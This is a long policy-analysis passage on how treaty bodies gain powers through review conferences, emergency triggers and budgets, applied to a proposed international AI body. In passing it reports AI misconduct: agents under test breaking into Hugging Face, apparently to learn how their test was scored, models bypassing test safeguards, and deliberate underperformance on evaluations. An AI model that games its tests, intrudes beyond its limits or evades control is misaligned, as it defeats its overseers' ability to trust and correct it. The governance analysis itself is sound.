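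The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so its parties have used review conferences to add more limited measures. The first conference, in 1980, only reaffirmed the treaty, but in 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information on high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. They expanded these confidence-building measures in 1991, and parties are supposed to report every year on agreed forms, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The measures are politically but not legally binding, and for most of the next three decades fewer than half of the parties sent in a report.

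The 1996 conference supported the talks on the verification protocol. The 2001 conference broke up over the protocol, and when delegates reconvened in 2002 they agreed only on a programme of annual meetings. In 2006 they created a very small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit. A few weeks earlier, according to the Acronym Institute, several states, most notably the United States, had seemed likely to resist any central support body. The 2011 conference renewed the unit's mandate, the 2016 conference agreed on little beyond further annual meetings, and the 2022 conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Forty years after the first reporting measures, there is still no formal system for verifying compliance, as NTI, an American group that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes. This is a discouraging precedent for an AI body founded to receive reports.

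Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted final documents by consensus at their review conferences in 2003, 2008 and 2013. They failed to do so in 2018 and 2023, both times mainly because of Syria's use of chemical weapons. Between the 2013 and 2018 conferences, they used an extraordinary meeting to make one of the largest additions to the OPCW's powers.

In 2015 the Security Council set up an investigation to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Its mandate ended in late 2017 after Russia vetoed a renewal. The Salisbury poisoning and another chemical attack in Syria followed in spring 2018. Eleven countries, including Britain and the United States, then asked for a special session of all the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. They needed the support of 64 states, a third of the membership, and got it, according to OPCW (2018). On 27 June 2018, about four weeks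 after the request, the parties voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to let the OPCW itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. They also let its head provide similar help to any other state that requested it for attacks on its own territory.

They did this without amending the convention. The decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), cites articles that let the parties decide any question within the convention's scope and oversee how states carry it out. Russia replied that only the Security Council could assign blame to states, and other opponents argued that the change required an amendment conference (McLeish, *Chemical weapons*). Five months later, the same dispute kept the states from agreeing on a final document at their review conference.

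The 2023 review conference adopted only a procedural report, even though delegates had agreed, or nearly agreed, on subjects such as the inspection of industry and cooperation against terrorism. The chair's explanation, that five days was too little time, is weak. According to Jakob, in *Chemical weapon control and disarmament*, the chair gave up on the second-to-last day although delegates could have gone on talking.

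### The amendment that followed Fukushima

Parties to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety report on the safety of their reactors and question each other's reports at review meetings about every three years. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and more than 160,000 people fled nearby towns. IAEA members endorsed an action plan that September, and the convention's parties held an extraordinary meeting in 2012.

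In December 2013 Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to legally require that nuclear plants be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid lasting contamination beyond the site. The amendment's last sentence, the costly part, applied the same objectives to existing plants. The review meeting in spring 2014 voted by a two-thirds majority to call an amendment conference within a year.

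The United States, which generated more nuclear power than any other country, and Russia, the largest exporter of reactors, worked against the proposal, diplomats told Swissinfo. Opponents argued that the amendment would get stuck in national parliaments, The Japan Times (2015) reported. Their concern was reasonable, because the amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties, or 58 of 77.

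The convention allows an amendment conference to adopt a text by a two-thirds vote of all parties if consensus fails, but the delegates agreed beforehand to proceed by consensus. Their chairman, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, said a "two tiered, two speed" system would be a clear loss, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). On 9 February 2015 the conference concluded that it could not agree on the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead.

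The declaration keeps the Swiss objective for new plants. For existing ones, it calls for safety reviews and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements. Governments must describe in their national reports how they are implementing it, and other parties can question them. Switzerland's nuclear regulator, ENSI, called the result a success in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. That is partly fair, because the declaration applied immediately to all parties, whereas the amendment might have taken many years to enter into force. But a government that ignores the declaration breaks no law, and the parties adopted it almost four years after a disaster that had contaminated land in a wealthy country and alarmed people around the world.

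### Kampala

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for the gravest international crimes. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, listed aggression among them, which roughly means a country's leaders launching an illegal war. However, the Court could not prosecute aggression until the parties to the treaty had agreed on a definition and on the conditions for prosecuting it. The statute also required a review conference seven years after it entered into force.

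Delegates met in Kampala, Uganda, in 2010, after a working group had spent years preparing a text. The delegates adopted it by consensus, though they could have held a two-thirds vote if consensus had failed. No recent war had prompted them to act. The main dispute was over the Security Council, whose permanent members wanted to decide which cases could go ahead.

The delegates reached agreement by limiting and postponing the Court's new power to try the crime of aggression. According to the ICC Review Conference's *The crime of aggression* (2010), the Court could use this power only after thirty ratifications and another decision by the parties after 1 January 2017. A party could opt out, and the Court could not try nationals of non-member states for aggression unless the Security Council referred the case. The power took effect on 17 July 2018, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's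 *Kampala Amendments*.

The limits mattered in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Court could not charge Russia's leaders with aggression because Russia is not a member. In July 2025 the parties met to review the rules and postponed a proposal to change them until a special session in 2029 (ICC Assembly of States Parties, 2025). The Global Institute for the Prevention of Aggression's *Outcome of the Special Session* (2025), a campaigners' account, blames France, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Japan for the delay. The invasion had therefore not yet led to stronger rules, even though the existing ones plainly failed to cover it.

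### Why some meetings produced rules

| Meeting | How the parties decided | Recent shock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1995 | A majority could decide | None | Treaty made permanent |
| International Criminal Court, 2010 | Consensus, with a vote in reserve | None | New crime, usable from 2018 |
| Nuclear safety, 2015 | Consensus by choice | Fukushima | Non-binding declaration |
| Chemical weapons, June 2018 | Vote | Salisbury and Syria | Power to identify attackers |
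| Chemical weapons, November 2018 | Consensus by custom | Salisbury and Syria | No final document |
| NPT, 2026 | Consensus by custom | War with Iran | No final document |

The two meetings of 2018 come close to a controlled comparison because they involved the same states, subject and shock. Voting seems to explain why their outcomes differed. The special session also considered only one question, whereas a review conference covers the whole treaty and gives opponents many more things to trade or block.

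Review conferences often decide by consensus out of habit, even when their rules allow a vote. The rules of NPT conferences permit a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but the parties have never adopted a final document that way. Before the 2023 chemical weapons review conference, some governments were interested in voting and others feared the political consequences, according to CBW Events (2023). Their fear was reasonable, because opponents of the June 2018 vote went on to fight the budget for the new task. Outvoting a state is also less useful when the rule depends on that state's cooperation, as a rule on American or Russian reactors would.

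Prepared texts helped in Kampala and in June 2018, when thirty other countries backed a British draft, but the 2026 NPT conference failed despite years of preparation. The effect of a shock depends on which countries it divides. Fukushima embarrassed no great power, yet the United States and Russia were still unwilling to pay for changes to old reactors. The attack on Iran turned a review of the whole treaty into an argument about the war.

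### What an AI body would need

A five-year cycle is too slow for AI. If states had founded a body in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, its first review would fall in 2028, nearly two years after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The two draft treaties that would cap AI training both schedule reviews more often. Yearly meetings would suit updating thresholds and reporting forms, especially if a scientific assessment came out a few months earlier, as in the ozone regime. Members could consider new kinds of duty at larger, less frequent reviews.

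The founders would also need to give members a way to meet after an incident. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one-third of its members call a special session, is a reasonable model. In a body of sixty members, any twenty could call a session, and neither Washington nor Beijing could prevent it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires a majority, which would be harder to assemble if many members feared offending the country where the developer is based. The founders could also let the head of the secretariat call a meeting, because the staff might learn of a danger from a company's confidential report before any government did.

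China, Russia and Iran questioned the motives of the countries that requested the OPCW's 2018 session, most of which were American allies. If the AI body required requests to come from several regions, they would carry more weight, but collecting the signatures would take longer. The OPCW needed roughly a month's notice, which is fast for diplomacy but very slow when an AI agent is spreading through computer networks. A session of the AI body could therefore decide on investigations and new rules, but officials would have to handle the emergency itself.

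American and Chinese delegates would probably bring disputes over chips, tariffs and Taiwan to any review. The founders could keep a quarrel over one proposal from blocking the others by having members decide each one separately, with a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. They would also need a broad clause like the one the OPCW's members used in June 2018. Without it, even a large majority could only recommend changes.

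### Clauses that act when states cannot agree

At most of these meetings, failure to agree left the rules as they were, which suited those who opposed changing them. Founders can avoid this with a default-outcome clause, under which powers lapse or tighten on a set date unless members decide otherwise.

When a body's powers expire unless renewed, the states that value those powers least gain leverage. Russia could end the Security Council's investigation in Syria with its veto alone, because the mandate expired without a renewal. In 1995, by contrast, the prospect of expiry weakened the nuclear powers. They cared most about keeping the NPT, so other states could demand concessions in return for making it permanent. The strongest supporters of an AI body would probably be middle powers that want protection from systems built elsewhere. The United States and China would lose little if incident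 reporting expired, so they could demand weaker rules in return for each renewal. The biological weapons support unit has faced a mild version of this problem, since its mandate runs only from one review conference to the next.

A tightening clause puts the burden of acting on those who oppose stricter rules. The Security Council adopted a strong one in 2015, when it lifted sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear deal. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that wanted sanctions could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September over the objections of Russia and China, which refuse to recognize them. The Kampala amendments contain a weaker version. If the Security Council has not ruled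 within six months on whether a state committed aggression, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court may proceed with the Court's permission.

Suppose an AI treaty requires developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the threshold falls to 10²⁵ at the first review unless two-thirds of the members vote to keep it. In a body of sixty, ten states that oppose the lower figure would have to find thirty more votes. Without this clause, if changes required consensus, any one of the ten could block the reduction. The clause would also make the body less dependent on a crisis to strengthen its rules, though a recent serious incident would make members less likely to vote to keep the higher threshold.

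Some governments would refuse to sign a treaty with such a clause. Kampala suggests that they accept a future power more readily if it is several years off and they can exempt themselves, but exemptions would excuse the countries with the largest developers. The clause must also specify the stricter rule years in advance, and a lower computing threshold might be the wrong remedy by the time it applied. A default is therefore safest for modest changes that members can describe now, such as requiring more frequent reports, lowering the threshold or making visits compulsory after a voluntary first round. For anything stronger, the clause could require members to vote on a prepared proposal by a set date, so reluctant governments would at least have to oppose it openly.

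## Emergency triggers agreed in advance

Besides default clauses, which take effect on a set date, founders can write triggers into the treaty. A trigger is a condition that, once met, starts a specified procedure or activates specified new powers. Governments then negotiate these terms before anyone knows whose laboratory will be at fault, and after an incident they only have to establish whether the condition has been met.

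Drafters have to settle four things: what condition counts as an emergency and how to measure it, who declares it, what happens next without a further vote, and how the emergency ends. If they name nobody to declare it, each government can wait for another to speak first. If no action follows automatically, the declaration does little more than publicize the emergency. Governments may refuse to declare an emergency if they fear it will not end. Oil importers and health ministries have both relied on triggers for decades, and the oil importers' triggers left much less to judgement.

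### The oil-sharing scheme of 1974

In October 1973 Arab producers cut oil output and stopped selling to the United States and several other countries. Prices roughly quadrupled within months. In November 1974 sixteen importing countries signed the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, which created the International Energy Agency (IEA), a body unrelated to the nuclear IAEA.

Before any emergency, each member had to hold enough oil, or substitutes such as spare production, to last 60 days (later 90) without net imports. Each also had to keep a plan ready for cutting consumption and make oil companies hand over data on production, stocks and prices. The agency's secretariat collects these data even when there is no emergency, and without them nobody could tell whether the trigger had been met.

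The International Energy Agency's emergency trigger is a fall in its members' combined oil supply, actual or reasonably expected, of at least 7 percent of their normal consumption. Every member must then cut consumption by 7 percent, and all must share the oil that remains. At 12 percent, the required cut rises to 10 percent. If one member alone loses more than 7 percent, it absorbs the first 7 percent and the others make up the rest.

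Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group has two members, each consuming 50 units of oil a day. Country A imports all of its oil, while country B produces 20 units and imports 30. A war cuts A's imports by 10 units a day, a tenth of the group's consumption. Both countries must cut consumption to 46.5 units, or 93 in total, but they have only 90. They draw the other 3 units from reserves in proportion to the stocks each must hold, about 1.9 from A and 1.1 from B. A then has a right to 46.5 − 1.9 = 44.6 units but has only 40. B must therefore send A 4.6 units a day and consume less itself, even though it has lost no supply.

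The procedure makes this duty hard to avoid. The secretariat, not a government, determines whether supply has fallen far enough to trigger the measures. A committee of members and then the Governing Board review that finding in 48-hour steps, which take about eight days in all. Members must carry out the measures within a further fifteen days unless a special majority votes to stop them, and an ordinary majority can later reverse that vote. Once the secretariat finds that supply has recovered, the measures lapse unless a special majority votes to keep them.

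Some parliaments gave their officials matching powers, as New Zealand did with the *International Energy Agreement Act 1976*. American law lets the government put oil-sharing rules into effect only after the International Energy Agency's members have activated the scheme, according to OpenJurist's *Authorities With Respect to International Energy Program*.

Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) have never activated its oil-sharing rule, which is triggered by a 7 percent loss of supply. When the 1979 revolution cut Iran's exports, the group's loss stayed below that threshold while oil prices more than doubled. Sweden asked the agency to apply the rule for a single country, without success. The trigger measured lost supply, but most of the damage came from higher prices. The US government still listed oil sharing among members' binding commitments in the Federal Register (1998),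 but since 1984 members have also been able to consult and release stocks together without a fixed threshold. According to IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, they "may decide" to do so after a severe disruption.

IEA members have agreed to release emergency oil stocks together six times by the agency's count, in 1991, 2005, 2011, twice in 2022 and in 2026. That year, war with Iran had nearly stopped traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The agency's director called an extraordinary meeting, and the next day, 11 March, all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, according to the IEA. By April, world supply had fallen by 12.8 million barrels a day since February, according to City AM's *IEA warns of 'record' oil drawdown*, or about 12 percent. The 1974 trigger counts only the members' own supply, so the world figure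 does not show whether they had crossed its threshold.

Eastern Eye's *IEA orders record oil reserve release* reported that Germany's economy minister called the 2026 release a "request" that her country would comply with, and each government set its own pace. The United States pledged about 172 million of the 426 million barrels that members eventually offered, although as a net exporter it has no duty to hold stocks, as KIOS's *Countries agree to a historic release of stockpiled oil* (2026) notes.

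In October G7 leaders agreed to release 100 million barrels of emergency oil stocks, which Yeni Şafak's *IEA chief says over 80% of emergency oil stocks already released* described as additional. But on 15 October the IEA's board referred to completing the release of the "remaining" 100 million or so, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026), so most of the G7 release seems to have been promised already. IEA members had released 349 million barrels by mid-November and expected to reach about 420 million by the end of February 2027 (Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer*).

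The automatic duty has gone unused for half a century, but the preparations that came with it have repeatedly been useful. Governments could release oil in March 2026 because most of them had for decades followed a rule requiring them to store it. For an AI body, the equivalent of those stocks would be records that developers must keep, testers with security clearances, and officials who already know one another.

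### Health emergencies

One of the two triggers in the International Health Regulations obliges a government to notify the WHO, and it is nearly mechanical. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball et al., 2026), national officials ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it may spread internationally and whether it may lead to travel or trade restrictions. If any two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. Smallpox, wild poliovirus, new types of human influenza and SARS must always be reported. Officials do not need to know the cause, because an event counts if it is "caused by or associated with" a listed disease or a new pathogen.

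The other trigger depends on the judgement of the WHO's Director-General, who may declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). This is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected state and an Emergency Committee of outside experts but makes the decision alone. The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, which are not binding and lapse after three months unless renewed, and ends the emergency after hearing the committee again. The WHO advised against travel restrictions on 30 January 2020, but many governments imposed them anyway.

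Successive Directors-General declared eight emergencies between 2009 and 2024, and nearly all provoked a dispute about timing.

| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | August 2010 | Critics called it alarmist when the pandemic proved mild |
| Polio | May 2014 | Still in force in 2025 | Whether an emergency can last a decade |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | March 2016 | More than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak |
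| Zika | February 2016 | November 2016 | Some experts thought it ended too soon |
| Ebola, DR Congo | July 2019 | June 2020 | The committee had advised against it three times |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2023 | The committee had split a week earlier |
| Mpox | July 2022 | May 2023 | The Director-General acted without the committee's agreement |
| Mpox | August 2024 | September 2025 | Africa's own health agency had declared a day earlier |

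The West African delay did the most harm. WHO officials discussed a declaration in early June 2014 but feared antagonizing the affected governments and hurting their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. In the Congolese case, committee members worried that other countries would respond by closing borders. Both groups considered the consequences of a declaration as well as whether the facts met the definition. An AI body's director would face the same temptation to delay if declaring an emergency cut billions from the value of a company whose home government paid much of the body's budget.

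On 11 March 2020 the WHO's head described COVID-19 as a pandemic. The word had no legal meaning in the Regulations, yet many governments did more in the following two weeks than they had since the formal declaration in January. Partly for this reason, the 2024 amendments added a "pandemic emergency" level, which took effect in September 2025. The Director-General may declare one when a PHEIC involves a communicable disease that is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely in several states, exceeding what their health systems can handle, and disrupting societies or economies, and that calls for rapid and fair international action.

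The new level changes little by itself, though a separate treaty could give it more force. Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which members adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, donating at least half of that. Members postponed the annex that would set out how this works. They therefore agreed on the trigger before agreeing on what each would have to contribute, whereas the oil importers settled contributions first.

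### What AI proposals leave blank

Gomez and colleagues, of the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, have written the most detailed criteria for deciding when to escalate an AI incident internationally. They compared the EU's and California's rules with those for disease, nuclear accidents, finance and aviation, and chose eight criteria that an assessor checks in sequence. The assessor asks whether AI was involved, then whether the threat is grave enough to report to other governments at once. If it is not, the assessor looks for related incidents and considers how severe the harm is, whether it can cross borders and whether it would be irreversible. The result is international escalation, only an alert, or no action.

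Three kinds of event trigger immediate escalation, even if no one has been hurt: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of the weights of a model that would greatly help attackers, and a system evading its developer's control. Existing laws miss much of this. California requires developers to report a theft of weights or a loss of control only if someone has died or been injured, and gives them fifteen days. The EU's and California's definitions both apply to single incidents, so a hundred small ones with a common cause may not count. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, regulators may not learn of a near miss until the final report, up to 60 days after the incident is resolved.

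The researchers tried their criteria on ten documented incidents. They judged that five warranted escalation, including an espionage campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool. Two warranted an alert and three warranted no action. The exercise helps find vague wording, though the researchers concede that other assessors might have judged differently. Their decision to discard an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin looks wrong. They discarded it partly because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, but the health rules they admire would not require that certainty. The paper also leaves open which institution should run the assessment.

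The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory proposed in TIME in late 2024, has a much more drastic consequence and a vaguer condition. Its signatories, which must include the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes would decide what counts as too close. The proposal does not explain what happens if the American and Chinese institutes disagree, or how the halt would end.

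Developers could keep building general models if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent (one in 50,000) a year, which the Observatory describes as the threshold for nuclear reactors. A regulator relying on experience alone would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure to be 95 percent confident of such a figure. Nuclear engineers instead combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model, so the regulator would have to either refuse every exemption or decide on the basis of opinion.

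The September 2026 Call settles even less, since its leaders only want to convene states when systems cross set levels of capability. The leaders justified it partly by citing incidents, including models that had bypassed test safeguards and entered real computer systems, the Hindustan Times reported. But the trigger they proposed depends on what systems can do, not on incidents. Still, attending a meeting requires little of governments, and they are far more likely to honour a duty to attend one than a duty to stop training.

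### Harm or capability

Victims, courts and journalists can see for themselves whether a trigger based on harm has been met. Such a trigger fits the expectation that governments will act after a warning shot, but it can take effect too late or not at all. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds under which investors' money would go to poor countries if an epidemic passed set thresholds. For Ebola these included at least 20 deaths in a second country. The Congolese outbreak of 2018 to 2020 killed more than 2,200 people, nearly all in one country, so the bonds did not pay out. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in April 2020, partly because the rules required a twelve-week wait.

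A capability threshold, a trigger based on what a system can do, could give an AI body new powers without any warning shot. This matters most to people who think the first great disaster may be unrecoverable. But testers have to detect the capability, and when few models are dangerous, many alarms will be false. Suppose institutes test 200 models a year, of which two are dangerous, and their test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. They would get about two correct alarms and ten false ones. Governments would soon stop trusting the test if each alarm halted a company's training, but ten false alarms a year would be tolerable if each only brought in a second team of testers.

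Developers can also game a test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. An AI developer could choose weak testers, give them too little time or train a model to do badly on the relevant questions. The model may also distort the result on its own. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so mainly to find out how OpenAI's test was scored.

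For most purposes, events such as a model escaping or its weights being stolen make better triggers than deaths or test scores. They reveal danger before great harm occurs, and it is usually possible to establish whether they happened. Their weakness is what Gomez and colleagues call "detection asymmetry", meaning that the developer is often the only party able to see such an event and has the least reason to report it.

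### Whether powerful states would pay

Governments can fail to act on a trigger even when it is measured perfectly. Under the EU's budget rules, a deficit above 3 percent of national income can start a procedure that ends in fines. In November 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit, and the other finance ministers let them off. After the euro crisis, governments adopted the oil importers' reversed vote, so that fines would go ahead unless a large majority objected. The leniency then came at an earlier step. In 2016 Spain and Portugal became liable for fines, and the European Commission, which had to propose the amount before the ministers voted, proposed zero.

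If governments that share a currency and a court behave this way, a promise to halt American or Chinese training automatically would be weak. The oil agreement suggests partial remedies. National law can give officials the necessary powers in advance, and the people who decide whether a trigger has been met can work for the body rather than the state concerned. Obligations can also become more demanding in stages, with information shared automatically and anything like a halt subject to a vote.

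### A draft trigger applied to the Hugging Face attack

An AI treaty could contain the following clause.

- **Condition:** there are reasonable grounds to suspect that an AI system, acting outside the limits set for it, has entered someone else's computers.
- **Declaration:** the head of the secretariat decides within 24 hours of a report from a developer, a victim or a member state. Two-thirds of members can overturn the decision.
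- **Consequences:** the secretariat warns all members, and developers in member states must preserve their records and search them for traces of the attack within 48 hours. Once a developer finds that its system was responsible, it must cut that system off from outside networks.
- **End:** the emergency lapses after 30 days unless members renew it.

The dates below come from OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the attack. The right-hand column assumes that the United States was a member and that Hugging Face could tell from the break-in that an AI agent might be responsible.

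| July 2026 | Who knew what | What the clause would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's systems held records of the attack, but its staff had not yet identified it | Nothing |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | Start the 24 hours for a declaration |
| 17 | The public knew of a break-in but not that OpenAI's agents were behind it | Warn members and order developers to search their records by the 19th |
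| 20 | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | Require OpenAI to report, if it had not done so already |

At best, the clause would have identified the source one day sooner. Its larger benefit would have been to alert other governments and developers three days before OpenAI knew, when nobody could rule out further targets. If Hugging Face had seen only an ordinary break-in, the clause would have triggered nothing until the 20th. The full scale of the attack became known only on 26 August, when METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it.

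Other triggers would have worked less well. California's rules on harm would probably not have required a report, because nobody died or was injured. California also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around controls, but not if the deception occurs in a test designed to elicit it, so lawyers could have argued over whether the attack counted. If it did count, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it. The EU's code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the deadline would have been 25 July if the code covered a model under test. A capability threshold would have depended on the results of tests like the one OpenAI was still running when the agents attacked.

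The longest delay was inside OpenAI, where the evidence sat for a week after the attack ended. A routine duty to monitor can shorten that delay, but an alarm clause cannot. Developers could be required to monitor agents during tests of hacking skill and to have a person able to stop the agents at any hour, much as members of the oil agreement must report their stocks even when there is no shortage. A narrow body could ask for this from its first day, and the records would later show whether anyone had been monitoring.

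## Budgets and voting rules that limit growth

Members also have to fund any new power their body gains through a clause, an amendment or a trigger. The IAEA drew up its model agreement for wider inspections in 1997, but its members did not agree on a significant budget increase until 2003. An AI body could likewise gain the right to inspect laboratories but have no inspectors to send. Governments that dislike a new power may find it easier to keep the budget down than to oppose the power openly.

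International organizations get their income mainly from assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are dues that members must pay under an agreed formula. Voluntary contributions come from governments, foundations or companies, which often earmark them for particular projects. The UN's formula, which many agencies adapt, starts from each country's share of world income, gives discounts to poor and indebted countries, and caps any single share at 22 percent. For 2025 to 2027 it assigns 22 percent to the United States, 20 percent to China and 5.7 percent to Germany.

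### Zero growth

Under zero real growth, the budget rises only enough to cover inflation. Under zero nominal growth, the amount stays the same, so inflation reduces what it can buy. The table tracks an invented budget of €10 million, with inflation at 3 percent a year and all amounts in first-year prices.

| Policy | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero nominal growth | €8.6m | €7.4m | €5.1m |
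| Zero real growth | €10m | €10m | €10m |
| 2 percent real growth | €11.0m | €12.2m | €15.8m |

At 3 percent annual inflation, a budget with zero nominal growth loses half its value in about 23 years. Real growth of 2 percent a year doubles a budget's value in about 35 years. A budget with zero real growth keeps pace with inflation, but if the work grows by 2 percent a year, the money available for each task falls by about a third in twenty years.

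### Three underfunded mandates

The Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large Western contributors, began imposing zero real growth on UN agencies' budgets in the 1980s and later moved to zero nominal growth, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), a Korea Times essay by two former officials. The IAEA was under these limits when inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 and when the Soviet Union's collapse left several new countries with nuclear material to inspect. By 1998 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, had warned members that further cuts would hamper the agency's work, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (1998).

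The increase finally came in July 2003, months after North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors and while the agency was investigating Iran. According to the IAEA's *Report to the Board of Governors by the Co-Chairmen* (2003), the regular budget would rise 10.2 percent by 2007, from $245.0 million to $270.1 million in 2003 prices. Verification would get more than three-quarters of the new money and grow 21.7 percent, from $89.3 million to $108.7 million. The secretariat had asked for $108.5 million for verification in 2004, three years before the budget would reach that level.

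Members also had to agree on a package of unrelated concessions. It extended a discount on safeguards costs for some poorer countries and gave members in arrears ten years instead of five to pay their debts. ElBaradei called the result a "long overdue" first step, according to the IAEA. World Nuclear News' *Bumpy road to budget deal* reports that a later American-led push for more money produced a budget increase of only 2.7 percent.

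The restraint has since tightened. For 2026 and 2027 the secretariat proposed zero real growth, but members agreed on zero nominal growth, at €442.1 million a year. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the loss in real terms at 3.8 percent a year, which accumulates from about €17 million in the first year to €34 million in the second, or €51 million in total. The agency also lists €159.4 million of operational work for 2026 that it can do only if donors pay for it.

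Donors can act faster than a budget committee. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the IAEA set up a voluntary fund to help states protect nuclear material from terrorists. Its regular budget for nuclear security was only about $1.1 million in 2003. The regular budget never came to cover the full cost, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (May 2026) still described the agency's nuclear security work as "overly reliant" on voluntary contributions. Donations could help a small AI body grow after a crisis, but donors can withdraw them once public attention moves on.

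Member dues covered only about 16 percent of the WHO's budget in 2020 and 2021, and donors had earmarked most of the rest, so the staff could not freely move money to a new threat. In 2022 its members agreed to raise dues in steps until they covered half of the core budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved increases of 20 percent in 2023 and again in 2025, which compound to 44 percent.

The American withdrawal undid much of this progress. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and began eliminating more than a fifth of its posts. Dues now nominally cover about a third of the budget, partly because the budget is smaller.

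The support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention is the closest match to an AI body founded to receive reports. It began with three staff in 2006, and in 2022 the convention's members agreed to add a fourth. Around 2020 the whole convention cost about $1.4 million a year. The unit's staff circulate members' annual reports but cannot check them. An AI body with four staff could archive incident reports but could not tell members what the incidents had in common.

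### When large members do not pay

An agency can run short of money even after its budget is approved. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the new head of the OPCW, Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 23 November 2026 that the agency was missing a quarter of its annual €83 million. By October the United States had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million share (The Times of Israel, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). If it has paid nothing since, it accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. The agency has used up an €8 million reserve and plans to pause operations in December, possibly including deployments to Syria, where inspectors have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons since Bashar al-Assad's fall.

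The IAEA nearly ran out of cash the same year. In June it could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid their dues, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the dues, and The Korea Times essay accuses both of paying late. Members lose their vote only when they are more than two years behind. That penalty has prevented long defaults, but states can still use late payment as pressure.

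Unpaid dues to the UN reached a record $1.57 billion by the end of 2025, more than double the amount a year earlier. In January 2026 Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse", according to Macao News' *The UN is on the verge of financial collapse*. The problem came partly from a rule that requires the UN to refund unspent money to members, even when it went unspent only because others had paid late. Members had just cut the 2026 budget by about 7 percent, and the United States had announced that it would leave dozens of international bodies.

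By August, Washington was preparing to pay $725 million, less than a fifth of what the UN said it owed, though the United States disputes the total. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* quotes Grossi, head of the IAEA and a candidate to succeed Guterres, as saying that dues are an obligation but that he did not find the American withholding "illogical". He added that other large contributors privately agreed with many of Washington's complaints. An AI body could expect the United States to withhold dues in the same way if one of its investigations embarrassed an American company.

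### Voting rules that freeze powers

Budgets, like review conferences, often depend on consensus even where the rules allow a vote. The IAEA's Statute lets members set the budget by a two-thirds majority, but they usually seek consensus. In May 2026 the EU and its members warned that repeated zero nominal growth meant "real cuts" and would not be sustainable, then supported the draft budget "in the spirit of consensus". When a majority that wants more money gives way like this, the members that want the smallest budget determine its size.

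The UN adopted a similar custom under financial pressure. Its Charter lets the General Assembly approve a budget by a two-thirds vote. In 1985 the US Congress threatened to cut American payments unless large contributors got votes on budget questions in proportion to their dues. The Assembly kept equal votes but agreed the next year to seek consensus on spending. Members reached consensus on the reduced 2026 budget, which the American delegate praised as "leaner", according to the research institute IISD.

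A veto gives the same power to named states. If a treaty required the Security Council to approve an AI body's new tasks, either the United States or China could block any new task on its own.

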